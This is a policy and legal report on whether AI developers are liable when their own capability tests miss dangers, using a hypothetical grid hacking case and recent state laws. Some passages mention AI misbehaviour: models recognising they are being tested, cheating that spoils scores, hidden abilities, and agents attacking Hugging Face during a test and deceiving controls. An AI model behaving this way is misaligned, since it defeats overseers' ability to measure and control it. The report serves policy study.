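The trial can't support that conclusion because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. Ten failed break-ins pose the same problem, but each attempt in this trial took a person eight weeks.

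The detailed results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without them. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they combined the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

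In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on written and computer-based work from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Together with the laboratory trial, this result suggests that written tests exaggerated how much the models of 2025 could help a beginner at a laboratory bench. One reason may be that much laboratory skill is hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

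This is a reason to treat a high exam score with caution, but Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their own trial as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a picture. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so a developer releasing a much stronger one in 2026 would be relying on a test of weaker models.

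Tests on practice networks can also overstate or understate what a model can do. AISI's networks have no defenders and no alarms, so they probably make a model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-protected company. Mythos Preview's failure on "Cooling Tower" in April may have made it look less dangerous than it is. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the sort of equipment the criminals shut down in the power supplier's case. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the test showed very little about how it would have handled the control system. Criminals who had already got past the office network by other means would have started at the control system.

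Real attackers can also combine tools that testers examine separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as one reason it is unclear whether chemical and biological tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, a developer that tests only its own model might miss what the model can do alongside a specialised biology program.

### When each weakness became public

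The identified-risk clause depended on what others knew at release, so the date of each warning matters. Somebody had clearly stated each weakness by the date given in the table below, and possibly earlier. An earlier statement would make no difference for a developer that released its model after that date.

| Weakness | Stated by | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning can remove refusals | 2023 | Yang and colleagues |
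| Models that fail without tools may succeed with them | 2024 | Apollo Research |
| A model can notice that it is in a test | 2024 | Anthropic |
| Fine-tuning may not recover a hidden ability | May 2024 | Roger |
| Leaked questions and narrow tests distort results | February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Laboratory results can differ sharply from written tests | February 2026 | Hong and colleagues |
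| Small budgets hide hacking ability | March 2026 | AISI and Irregular |
| Cheating can make a score impossible to interpret | June 2026 | METR |

Wallace and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues' work as early evidence that attackers could train a model to stop refusing requests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus began, without prompting, to reason about being tested during an information-retrieval task. Anthropic's report was little more than an observation, and a careful developer might have ignored it as a curiosity. The developer would have had more trouble ignoring the 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which systematically examined models' ability to recognize when they are being tested.

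The chance of missing an ability through too few attempts isn't in the table because it is elementary probability. No developer could plausibly say that it had to wait for a rival to discover this risk.

The date when small budgets became a problem is the most useful one for a developer defending an older test. AISI and Irregular wrote that extra budget had rarely changed results until about November 2025, so a developer that used a low limit in the summer of 2025 was relying on a roughly correct belief. Their evidence covered only hacking, and they said other fields needed more research. McFadyen and colleagues extended the finding to mathematics and expert knowledge in June 2026, but not to medical questions. A biology test with a small budget would therefore have been easier to defend in April 2026 than a hacking test with the same budget.

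In the power supplier's case, Apollo Research had described the general weakness of testing without tools about two years before the release, well before the rival's more specific report. If the company had connected the tools but stopped each attempt at 2 million tokens, the supplier would have had a weaker case, because AISI and Irregular published their warning only in March 2026, after the company had finished its tests.

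## How negligence and product liability law treat a developer that passed its own tests

Even without SB 1047 or a similar statute, the power supplier could sue the company under ordinary tort law, either for negligence or for supplying a defective product. In a negligence case, the company's tests are evidence of care, and the jury decides whether they were good enough. Product liability can be strict, which means the jury looks mainly at the product, so a company that tested carefully can still lose. Claims that a company failed to warn of a danger are a partial exception, since they depend on what anyone could have known at the time.

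### Following industry custom

The company might first argue that its three weeks of tests were as thorough as those of most other developers. The classic case on this argument is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast passed a safe harbour in fair weather, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds, but neither tug received it because the only radios on board were the masters' own and didn't work. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had done what most of the industry did.

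Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice in a trade is usually careful enough, but that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. He concluded that an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages". By "tests" he meant standards of care, but the sentence also fits AI developers that set their own safety tests.

Custom still counts as evidence, and a developer that did what all its rivals did is in a much better position than one that did less, but proving that it followed custom does not end the case. Courts treat written standards the same way. In 2013 another federal appeals court repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a defendant was negligent. Following an industry group's testing guidance would therefore help a developer but not guarantee that it wins.

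Hand's decision was easier because some tugs had radios and others did not. He thought a court could at least say that the first group was right and the others "too slack". The power supplier would make the same argument about the rival that tested its model with hacking tools. It would still have to persuade the jury that the rival was right, because Hand did not hold the tugs liable merely because one competitor had radios. He also found that a radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and that a tug's crew could learn of some dangers only by radio.

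A Washington State court went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). It held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap and harmless test for glaucoma, even though the disease is rare at that age and their profession did not routinely test for it. The case is unusual because courts tend to defer to doctors about medical practice. AI developers are unlikely to get that much deference while their testing methods are so new.

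The *Hooper* decision also covered the barges, whose contracts excused the owner if it had used "reasonable means" to make them seaworthy, much like a private safe harbour. The owner had inspected the barges, but the court found that its examination of the pumps was perfunctory and that a proper one would have prevented the loss. The owner therefore lost the contract's protection. A developer that relies on a superficial test is in a similar position, although its duty comes from tort law rather than a contract.

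### What a manufacturer has to know

The company might also say that its testers had never heard of the rival's report. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, Judge Wisdom (1973) rejected that kind of excuse from manufacturers. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and died of diseases it caused. None of the manufacturers had warned him or tested how their products affected the workers who used them. A jury found the manufacturers liable, and a federal appeals court, applying Texas law, upheld the verdict.

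Judge Wisdom held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They have to keep up with the science, and the law presumes that they know its findings. They also have to test their own products, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved", and may not wait for others to warn of a danger. A company that sells access to a model that might help shut down a power grid would therefore have to do more research than one that sells a spelling checker.

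The asbestos research also included something very like a false negative. In 1945 researchers examined insulation workers in navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 percent of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually cannot diagnose the disease until ten to twenty years after exposure begins. The researchers also cautioned that steadier exposure to heavy dust would have produced many more cases. A 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of asbestosis in almost half of them. An expert would have seen that the 1945 study could not have detected most of the disease, and should likewise notice from the company's test report that nobody connected any tools.

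Judge Wisdom limited the duty to warn to dangers that were reasonably foreseeable or that science could have discovered. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), the California Supreme Court let asbestos companies argue, in defence against failure-to-warn claims, that even the leading scientists of the time could not have known of the danger. The defence is available even when the claim is for strict liability. It depends on whether the best generally accepted science of the time could have revealed the risk. It therefore protects a developer whose model has an ability nobody yet knew how to test for, but does little for a developer that left out a known test.

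### Weighing the cost of another test

No developer can run every possible test, so the law needs some way of deciding when a developer may stop testing. Judge Hand proposed a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the man in charge of the barge had been away for 21 hours.

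Hand wrote that the duty to take a precaution depends on the probability of the accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than P × L. When the choice is about an extra precaution, P is how much that precaution reduces the probability of the accident, because the rest of the risk remains either way.

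Suppose an extra round of capability tests costs $3 million and reduces the chance of a $500 million loss from 4 percent to 3 percent. The reduction is worth 1 percent of $500 million, or $5 million, so a careful developer would run the tests. It would run them for any reduction greater than 0.6 percentage points. The table adds two precautions with invented probabilities. The $7,000 figure is the earlier estimate for giving a model ten attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks with a large computing budget.

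| Precaution | Cost | Reduction in the chance of the loss | Expected loss avoided | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra round of tests | $3 million | 1 percentage point | $5 million | Yes |
| Second extra round | $3 million | 0.4 points | $2 million | No |
| Ten attempts at 70 hacking tasks | $7,000 | 0.01 points | $50,000 | Yes |

A developer will find it very hard to justify skipping a cheap test. Brookings noted in 2024 that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading downloadable models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer about to publish such a model can hardly argue that testing a copy without safeguards was too expensive.

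Whether the expensive round is worth its cost depends almost entirely on the assumed drop of one percentage point in risk. A test reduces risk only if it reveals the ability and the developer then does something that prevents the harm. If the extra round would catch the ability half the time, and the developer's response would then prevent half of the attacks, the 4 percent risk falls by a quarter, to 3 percent. If the response would prevent only a quarter of the attacks, the risk falls by half a point, and the extra round avoids an expected loss of only $2.5 million, less than its $3 million cost.

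The burden also includes lost sales, on top of the testers' bill. If the extra round delays the release and costs another $4 million in sales, B rises to $7 million and the company was right to skip the round. The company's lawyers would certainly argue this, and the supplier's experts would reply that most of those sales were only postponed.

Nobody can measure these probabilities well. One expert might say the extra tests reduce the risk by 0.3 percentage points and another by 3, so the expected benefit could be anywhere from $1.5 million to $15 million. Hand put no numbers into his own formula and offered it only to make the idea clearer. He held that the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours in a busy wartime harbour, and he left open whether custom should decide the question at night. A jury in an AI case would probably reason similarly, asking whether the missing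 test was cheap and obvious or expensive and speculative.

### "Should have known" and the identified-risk clause

Negligence law and the identified-risk clause both require deciding whether a developer should have anticipated a problem, but they rely on different evidence.

| Question | Negligence law | Identified-risk clause |
|---|---|---|
| Whose knowledge counts? | A careful expert's | That of any other developer of a comparable model, or of a listed body |
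| Does a rival's unpublished finding count? | Only if the defendant knew of it or should have found out | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Does a university's published finding count? | Yes | Not by itself, unless the university was on the list |
| Does one finding settle foreseeability? | No, the jury weighs it | Yes |
| Does later knowledge matter? | It can, for example by creating a duty to warn | Not after release |

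The clause was stricter than negligence law about secret and disputed findings. When developers' findings conflict, a jury in a negligence case can decide that a careful expert would have sided with the majority, but under the clause a single rival's finding was enough. The *Anderson* test differs from the clause even more, because it depends on generally accepted science, and a single company's result may not be generally accepted.

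In *Borel*, Judge Wisdom expected manufacturers to investigate their own products whether or not anyone else had found a problem. The clause was looser because it covered only problems that others had already found. A developer that claimed the exemption before training could skip the capability tests, which *Borel* would not have allowed.

In a lawsuit, the clause would have settled foreseeability, but the jury would still have had to decide whether the finding applied to this model and whether the developer had ignored it. The supplier might also have been able to use the statute in its own negligence case. California courts can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed, though the defendant can rebut that presumption.

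On other questions, the California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended in April, was meant to guide juries without binding them. It listed factors for the model jury instructions, including whether the developer had investigated, documented and accurately measured the relevant risks as far as the state of the art allowed, and whether fully following its own safety protocol might plausibly have avoided the harm. These are ordinary negligence questions that a jury could consider today without the bill.

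### Whether an AI model is a product

Negligence law applies to any careless conduct, but strict product liability applies only to products, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is one. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to two people who had relied on its mushroom encyclopedia and eaten poisonous mushrooms. The court treated the book's contents as ideas, which are not products, but suggested in passing that software might be a product if it failed to do what its designers intended. A language model has features of both books and software. It produces text, but the criminals in the power supplier's case used it as a tool.

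Even if the model is a product, the supplier has to show that it was defective. The defect would have to be something like missing safeguards or unrestricted access to a dangerous ability, because a model that is good at breaking into networks has not malfunctioned. In California, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweighed its benefits. Ordinary consumers have few expectations about how well a model should resist criminals, so the second test fits better. It also helps the supplier, because once the supplier shows that the design caused its injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. The company would need good evidence about its model's abilities, which its February tests would not provide.

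### Criminals and purely financial losses

The company did not attack anybody, and California courts do not generally require people to protect strangers from criminals. The courts are more willing to find a duty when the defendant's own conduct created the danger. The supplier would argue that the company created the danger by selling a powerful tool to anyone who paid.

Courts have long disagreed about how far people must guard against interference by others. Hand mentioned two earlier harbour cases. In one, a judge excused the owner of a boat that boys had maliciously cast loose. In the other, the court blamed a cargo boat whose keeper had gone ashore for breakfast, because the keeper must have known that dock workers were likely to cast off its lines. One way to reconcile the cases is that the second owner had more reason to expect interference. That reasoning counts against the company,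 because it ran its tests to find out whether attackers could use the model, so it had plainly foreseen that they might try.

Liability also depends on the type of loss. In negligence cases, courts readily compensate injury and property damage but are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area. If the attack burned out the supplier's equipment, the supplier can claim for the equipment and probably for the income it lost as a result. Its claim is much weaker if the criminals only switched everything off. Shops and factories that lost a week's trade in the blackout would probably recover nothing.

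Strict liability has a similar limit. The rule Wisdom applied in *Borel* covers "physical harm", which does not fit lost sales. SB 1047 had no such restriction and let courts award damages to anyone "aggrieved" by a violation.

The power supplier's own conduct could also reduce its award. In *Carroll Towing*, the owner of the sunken barge recovered all of its collision losses but only two thirds of its losses from the sinking, which its employee could have prevented. If the supplier had left its control systems open to the internet, the company would ask for a similar reduction.

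### Proving what better tests would have changed

To prove causation, the supplier has to show that the missing test would have revealed the dangerous ability and that the company would then have prevented the harm.

The first part can be fairly easy to prove if the developer has kept the model, because experts can run the missing test. In the power supplier's case, the model succeeded at most of the break-ins once the experts gave it hacking tools. For the second part, the supplier needs evidence of what the developer would have decided in a situation it never faced.

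The court in *The T.J. Hooper* had unusually good evidence of this kind. Four other tows had gone into harbour that day. The masters who testified said that a forecast had helped them decide, and the one they heard was milder than the one the two tugs missed. The master of one of the tugs admitted that he would have gone in too if he had heard the missed forecast. The other master said the same, but the court gave his answer less weight because the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning". The court still held the tugs liable, even though the missed forecast had not predicted a gale nearly as strong as the one that came.

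The power supplier could look for similar evidence. If the rival had restricted access to its own model after finding that tools made it dangerous, that would suggest how a careful company responds to such a result. The company's own safety policy might be even better evidence. If the company had promised there to delay any model that broke into more than half of the practice machines, it could hardly claim that it would have released the model despite that result.

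Without evidence like this, a careless developer may still win. In the worked example, the extra $3 million round of testing would have been worth running, but it would have prevented only one loss in four. A plaintiff normally has to prove a more than even chance that the omission made the difference. If nobody can tell which losses the testing would have prevented, no victim can recover damages, not even the quarter who would have been spared.

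A court would also have to decide how much of the damage the model caused. In the state's experiment, teams with only hacking tools took over two of the twenty machines, and teams that also had the model took over thirteen. The company would argue that it should pay only for the damage the criminals could not have done without the model, much as Hand separated the damage caused by the collision from the damage caused by the sinking. That argument works if the losses can be divided machine by machine. If the whole system went down because thirteen machines were taken over, the company might have to pay for the entire loss.

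### Lawsuits against AI developers

The best-known lawsuits against AI developers concern conversations with vulnerable users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. The ruling assumed that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether they were.

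The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* lists strict liability and negligence claims, each covering both ChatGPT's design and a failure to warn, along with unfair competition, wrongful death and a claim on behalf of their son's estate. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the parents' argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *Garcia* had already asked a court to apply product liability law to a chatbot of this kind, although the law firm Tyson & Mendes wrote that no earlier lawsuit seemed to have done so.

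The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week so that it could release GPT-4o ahead of a Google announcement. If they prove this, a jury could treat the hurry as evidence of carelessness, but the Raines would still have to show that the missing weeks of testing would have changed something. Another of their allegations avoids that problem. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, which makes the precaution look easy to take and its omission look deliberate.

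OpenAI denies responsibility and said in a court filing that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, as covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it. The family's lawyer, quoted by ThePrint, objected that OpenAI was also blaming Raine for breaking its terms of use when he had used ChatGPT as it was programmed to work.

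In a later case, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died in mid-2025, allege that ChatGPT's design isolated him from other people and made him dependent on it, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). In February 2026, Judge Murphy issued an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* on coordinating the California lawsuits, which include *Raine* and at least eight others (Murphy, 2026).

Another pair of cases concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court. On 13 April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the son's case on the ground that the mother's was pending, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Courthouse News reports that the judge substantially doubted that the state case would resolve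 the federal one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether OpenAI had been careless.

These cases are of limited help to the power supplier because they are mostly about how a chatbot behaves, which a capability test does not measure, and because the people harmed were users or their relatives. But they will probably produce the first detailed rulings on whether a language model is a product and how much a developer's own safety tests count in its favour.

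### AB 316

California's AB 316 took effect in January 2026. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which this defence had succeeded. It cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

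Business groups worried that courts would read the bill to exclude all evidence of how an AI system had behaved, even when that evidence mattered to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The committee replied that plaintiffs still had to prove every part of their case and that defendants could present relevant evidence.

AB 316 would make little difference to the power supplier, since criminals directed the attack. The law matters more when a model does something nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. In a California lawsuit over such an attack, a developer could not defend itself merely by blaming the agents. It could still argue that it had tested them carefully and had no reason to expect an attack, so its tests remain as useful to its defence as they were before the law.

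### The debate over strict liability

Weil wanted strict liability because SB 1047 spared developers that made reasonable mistakes. Weil argues that the law already has a suitable rule, which covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and crop dusting. It applies if an activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant, foreseeable risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Training models with more than 10^26 operations is uncommon, and Weil says that nobody knows how to make such models safe.

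In his worked example, a developer that skips an extra $3 million round of tests has a 4 percent chance of causing a $500 million loss. Under strict liability, it would pay $20 million on average, or $15 million if it ran the extra round, so running it saves money. Under negligence law, victims recover nothing if they can't prove that the extra round would have prevented their particular loss, and the developer saves $3 million by skipping it. Strict liability also doesn't require a court to work out which test was missing, which the developer knows far better than any jury.

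This advantage disappears if the developer can't pay the damages, which is why Weil also wanted compulsory insurance and punitive damages. A company with assets of $200 million can lose at most $200 million, so cutting the risk by one percentage point saves it only $2 million on average, and it skips the tests under either rule.

Weil regards the effect on innovation as the strongest argument against his position. He replies that if a model creates more value than harm, it should still be profitable to build. That is true only if the developer can collect enough of the value. Suppose a model would earn its developer $12 million, give users another $30 million in value beyond what they pay, and cause an expected $15 million of harm even after good testing. Releasing it would leave society $27 million better off, but under strict liability the developer would lose $3 million and so wouldn't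 release it. The developer might solve this by raising its prices, unless it gives the model away.

Making only the malicious user liable, as CalChamber proposed, would do little for victims. The criminals who attacked the power supplier are unlikely to have $600 million, even if the police find them. Holding the developer liable as well would not excuse the criminals.

The rule about dangerous activities also fits some AI accidents better than others. Blasting can injure the neighbours even if everyone involved is careful. In the power supplier's case somebody committed a serious crime, so it is hard to say that all actors took reasonable care. The rule suits cases where a model causes harm without anyone misusing it, but a court would still ask whether better precautions could have removed most of the danger. If competent testing reliably caught dangerous abilities, little risk would remain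 after everyone took care, and courts would have no reason to go beyond negligence. Weil's argument depends on the tests being much less reliable than that.

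## What the laws passed since 2024 require and excuse

None of the main laws passed since SB 1047 lets a developer end a lawsuit merely by showing that its own tests found nothing. Most of them also don't punish a developer if those tests turn out to be wrong. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and describe the results honestly. People harmed by a model still have to rely mainly on ordinary tort law. The European Union goes further by requiring some developers to test their models. From 9 December 2026, its strict liability rules for defective products will also expressly cover software.

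### What replaced the exemption in SB 1047

After the exemption was removed, passing a safety test no longer released a developer from any of the bill's duties. The final text of the California Senate bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have required every developer of a covered model to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing critical harm, and then to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. A developer that tested carefully but missed something could still have met both duties.

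The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains that Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly, nobody can foresee every harm, and courts already knew the term "reasonable care".

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered four factors, which were "relevant but not conclusive". Most came from the list that the spring texts had given the Frontier Model Division for its model jury instructions.

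| Factor in April 2024 | What happened to it by August |
|---|---|
| Rigour and detail of the developer's safety protocol | Kept, as the protocol's "quality" |
| Comparison with similar developers' protocols | Kept, and extended to how well developers carried them out |
| Extent and quality of safeguards and capability testing | No longer separate, but partly covered by the quality of the developer's "evaluation" of risks |
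| Whether the developer followed its protocol, and whether doing so fully might have avoided the harm | Only the part about following the protocol survived |
| Whether the developer investigated, documented and accurately measured the risks, as far as the state of the art allowed | Kept, without "accurately" or the reference to the state of the art |

Removing the word "accurately" helps a developer whose safety test missed a danger. Under the April version, a jury might have counted the wrong result against the developer, unless the state of the art allowed nothing better. The August version instead made the quality and rigour of the testing the factor, and even rigorous testing can give a wrong result.

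The comparison with other developers kept a little of the identified-risk clause's effect. Under the clause, the rival's discovery about hacking tools would have settled whether the weakness was foreseeable. Under the final text, the Attorney General would have compared the two companies' protocols, and the company's would have looked worse if only the rival's required tests with tools. If the rival had made the discovery by accident and never changed its protocol, the comparison would have shown no difference on this point. Developers would also have had to publish their protocols, with some redactions, so each could have known roughly what a court would compare its own protocol with.

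NIST and other standard-setting bodies stayed in the bill too, but a developer only had to "consider" their guidance.

The final text separately barred a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. This provision didn't mention care or foreseeability, so the state might have argued that releasing a dangerous model broke the rule however well the developer had tested it. A court would probably have rejected that argument, because the four factors would have had little purpose if a careful developer could still lose.

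The August amendments also weakened the spring requirement that a developer name its tests and passing results before training. The developer still had to identify a testing procedure before training, but could record the specific tests later, before release. Calvin justified the change by saying that testers learn as they go. They do, but a developer that chooses its tests late can also choose ones its model will pass.

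### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's next bill on the subject, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. With each new model, the developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

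SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the tests. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. In practice, the duty to test comes from the developer's own promises. The company in the power supplier's case would have broken the law if it had promised to test its model with hacking tools and had not done so, but leaving the tools out would not by itself have been a violation if its framework had never mentioned them.

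A safety test that misses a danger can also lead a developer to make a false statement about risk. SB 53 prohibits a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exception requires both, so a developer that honestly believed its statement can still violate the law if the statement was unreasonable.

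Suppose the company writes in March 2026 that its model "failed most of the practice break-ins we set it". This is true but may mislead if the company omits that the model had no tools. If it instead writes that the model "poses no catastrophic risk from hacking", the statement may be false, and the company has to defend it as reasonable. The rival's public report of 15 January would be good evidence against that defense. This is the closest SB 53 comes to the identified-risk clause, but a court would weigh the report with the other evidence, and a rival's secret finding would hardly make an honest statement unreasonable.

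The exception was added late. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 prohibited false statements without excusing reasonable ones. It also required developers to describe how, if at all, they excluded certain models from their safety protocols because the models posed no material catastrophic risk. This requirement, which is not in the final law, slightly resembled SB 1047's exemption because it assumed that developers would clear some models themselves. The final law also dropped yearly independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

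The power supplier's case shows how narrow SB 53 is. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack caused $600 million in damage. A cyberattack also counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the criminals directed the model in this case. The attack would have fit the definition if they had given the model a target and left it alone, and if the damage had been twice as large.

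Even if the Attorney General proved a false statement, the penalty would be at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the supplier's loss, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. But SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so the supplier could still bring its negligence case and use the company's framework as evidence of what the company thought careful testing involved.

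SB 53 does little to spread knowledge of testing failures. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but a missed capability is not an incident in itself. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 caused no reported injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had used deception to get round OpenAI's controls, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of the reports, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, and developers will seldom learn much from them about which tests to run next.

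### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

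The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the RAISE Act's original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53, which dropped the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

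New York's amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same exception as SB 53 for honest and reasonable statements. Its framework requirement is worded slightly more strictly. A developer has to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas SB 53 requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The developer also has to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. A new state office can add reporting and publication requirements, so New York could later require more information about tests without passing another law.

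The Act creates no private right to sue over violations, but it doesn't affect existing claims. It also still allows a developer to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" caused the harm. In the power supplier's case, the company would argue that the criminals caused it. The company could make the same argument in California, because AB 316 allows evidence of other people's fault (DLA Piper, 2025).

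Illinois passed the third of these laws, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper (2026), its drafters mostly chose the stronger version where the California and New York laws differed, taking whistleblower protection from California and higher penalties for repeat violations from New York.

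Illinois also added an audit requirement that neither of the other two states had. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so the report should still exist if a disaster leads to a lawsuit.

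According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements. It does not check whether a model is dangerous. An auditor could compare the company's three weeks of tests with a framework that never mentioned hacking tools and correctly report that the company had kept its promises, even though the test was still wrong. An audit is more useful against a developer that promised good tests and then skipped them.

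As in New York, only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, which expressly states that it creates no private right of action. Wilson Sonsini points out that California's SB 53 has no equally explicit bar, although only the state can seek civil penalties under it. A California plaintiff therefore has slightly more room to argue that a violation is evidence of negligence.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

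SB 813, a California bill introduced by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have protected developers from lawsuits by people their models harmed, which SB 1047's exemption did not do. Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence to a lawsuit, except for intentional misconduct.

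In the power supplier's case, that would have ended the claim for property damage. The supplier would have lost even if it had proved that the company ignored the rival's report and that a competent test would have cost a few thousand dollars. The certificate only had to be valid at the time of the injury, so a developer that learned of a new danger after certification would also have kept its protection until the certifier acted.

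In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that the bill's defence for developers of certified models would also protect companies using those models. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but sends them out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family can't recover damages because the software is certified. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

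Supporters thought that the technology changed too quickly for traditional regulators and that independent experts could update their standards faster. This is a reasonable argument for expert auditors, but it doesn't explain why an audit should defeat a victim's claim. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, pointed out that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care. The remaining argument for a shield is that developers might not volunteer for a demanding audit unless they got something in return. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough.

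At the April 2025 hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could rebut it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to produce evidence of carelessness, so the presumption would have changed little. The power supplier might well have rebutted it with the rival's report and the company's test plan, though the certificate could still have impressed a jury.

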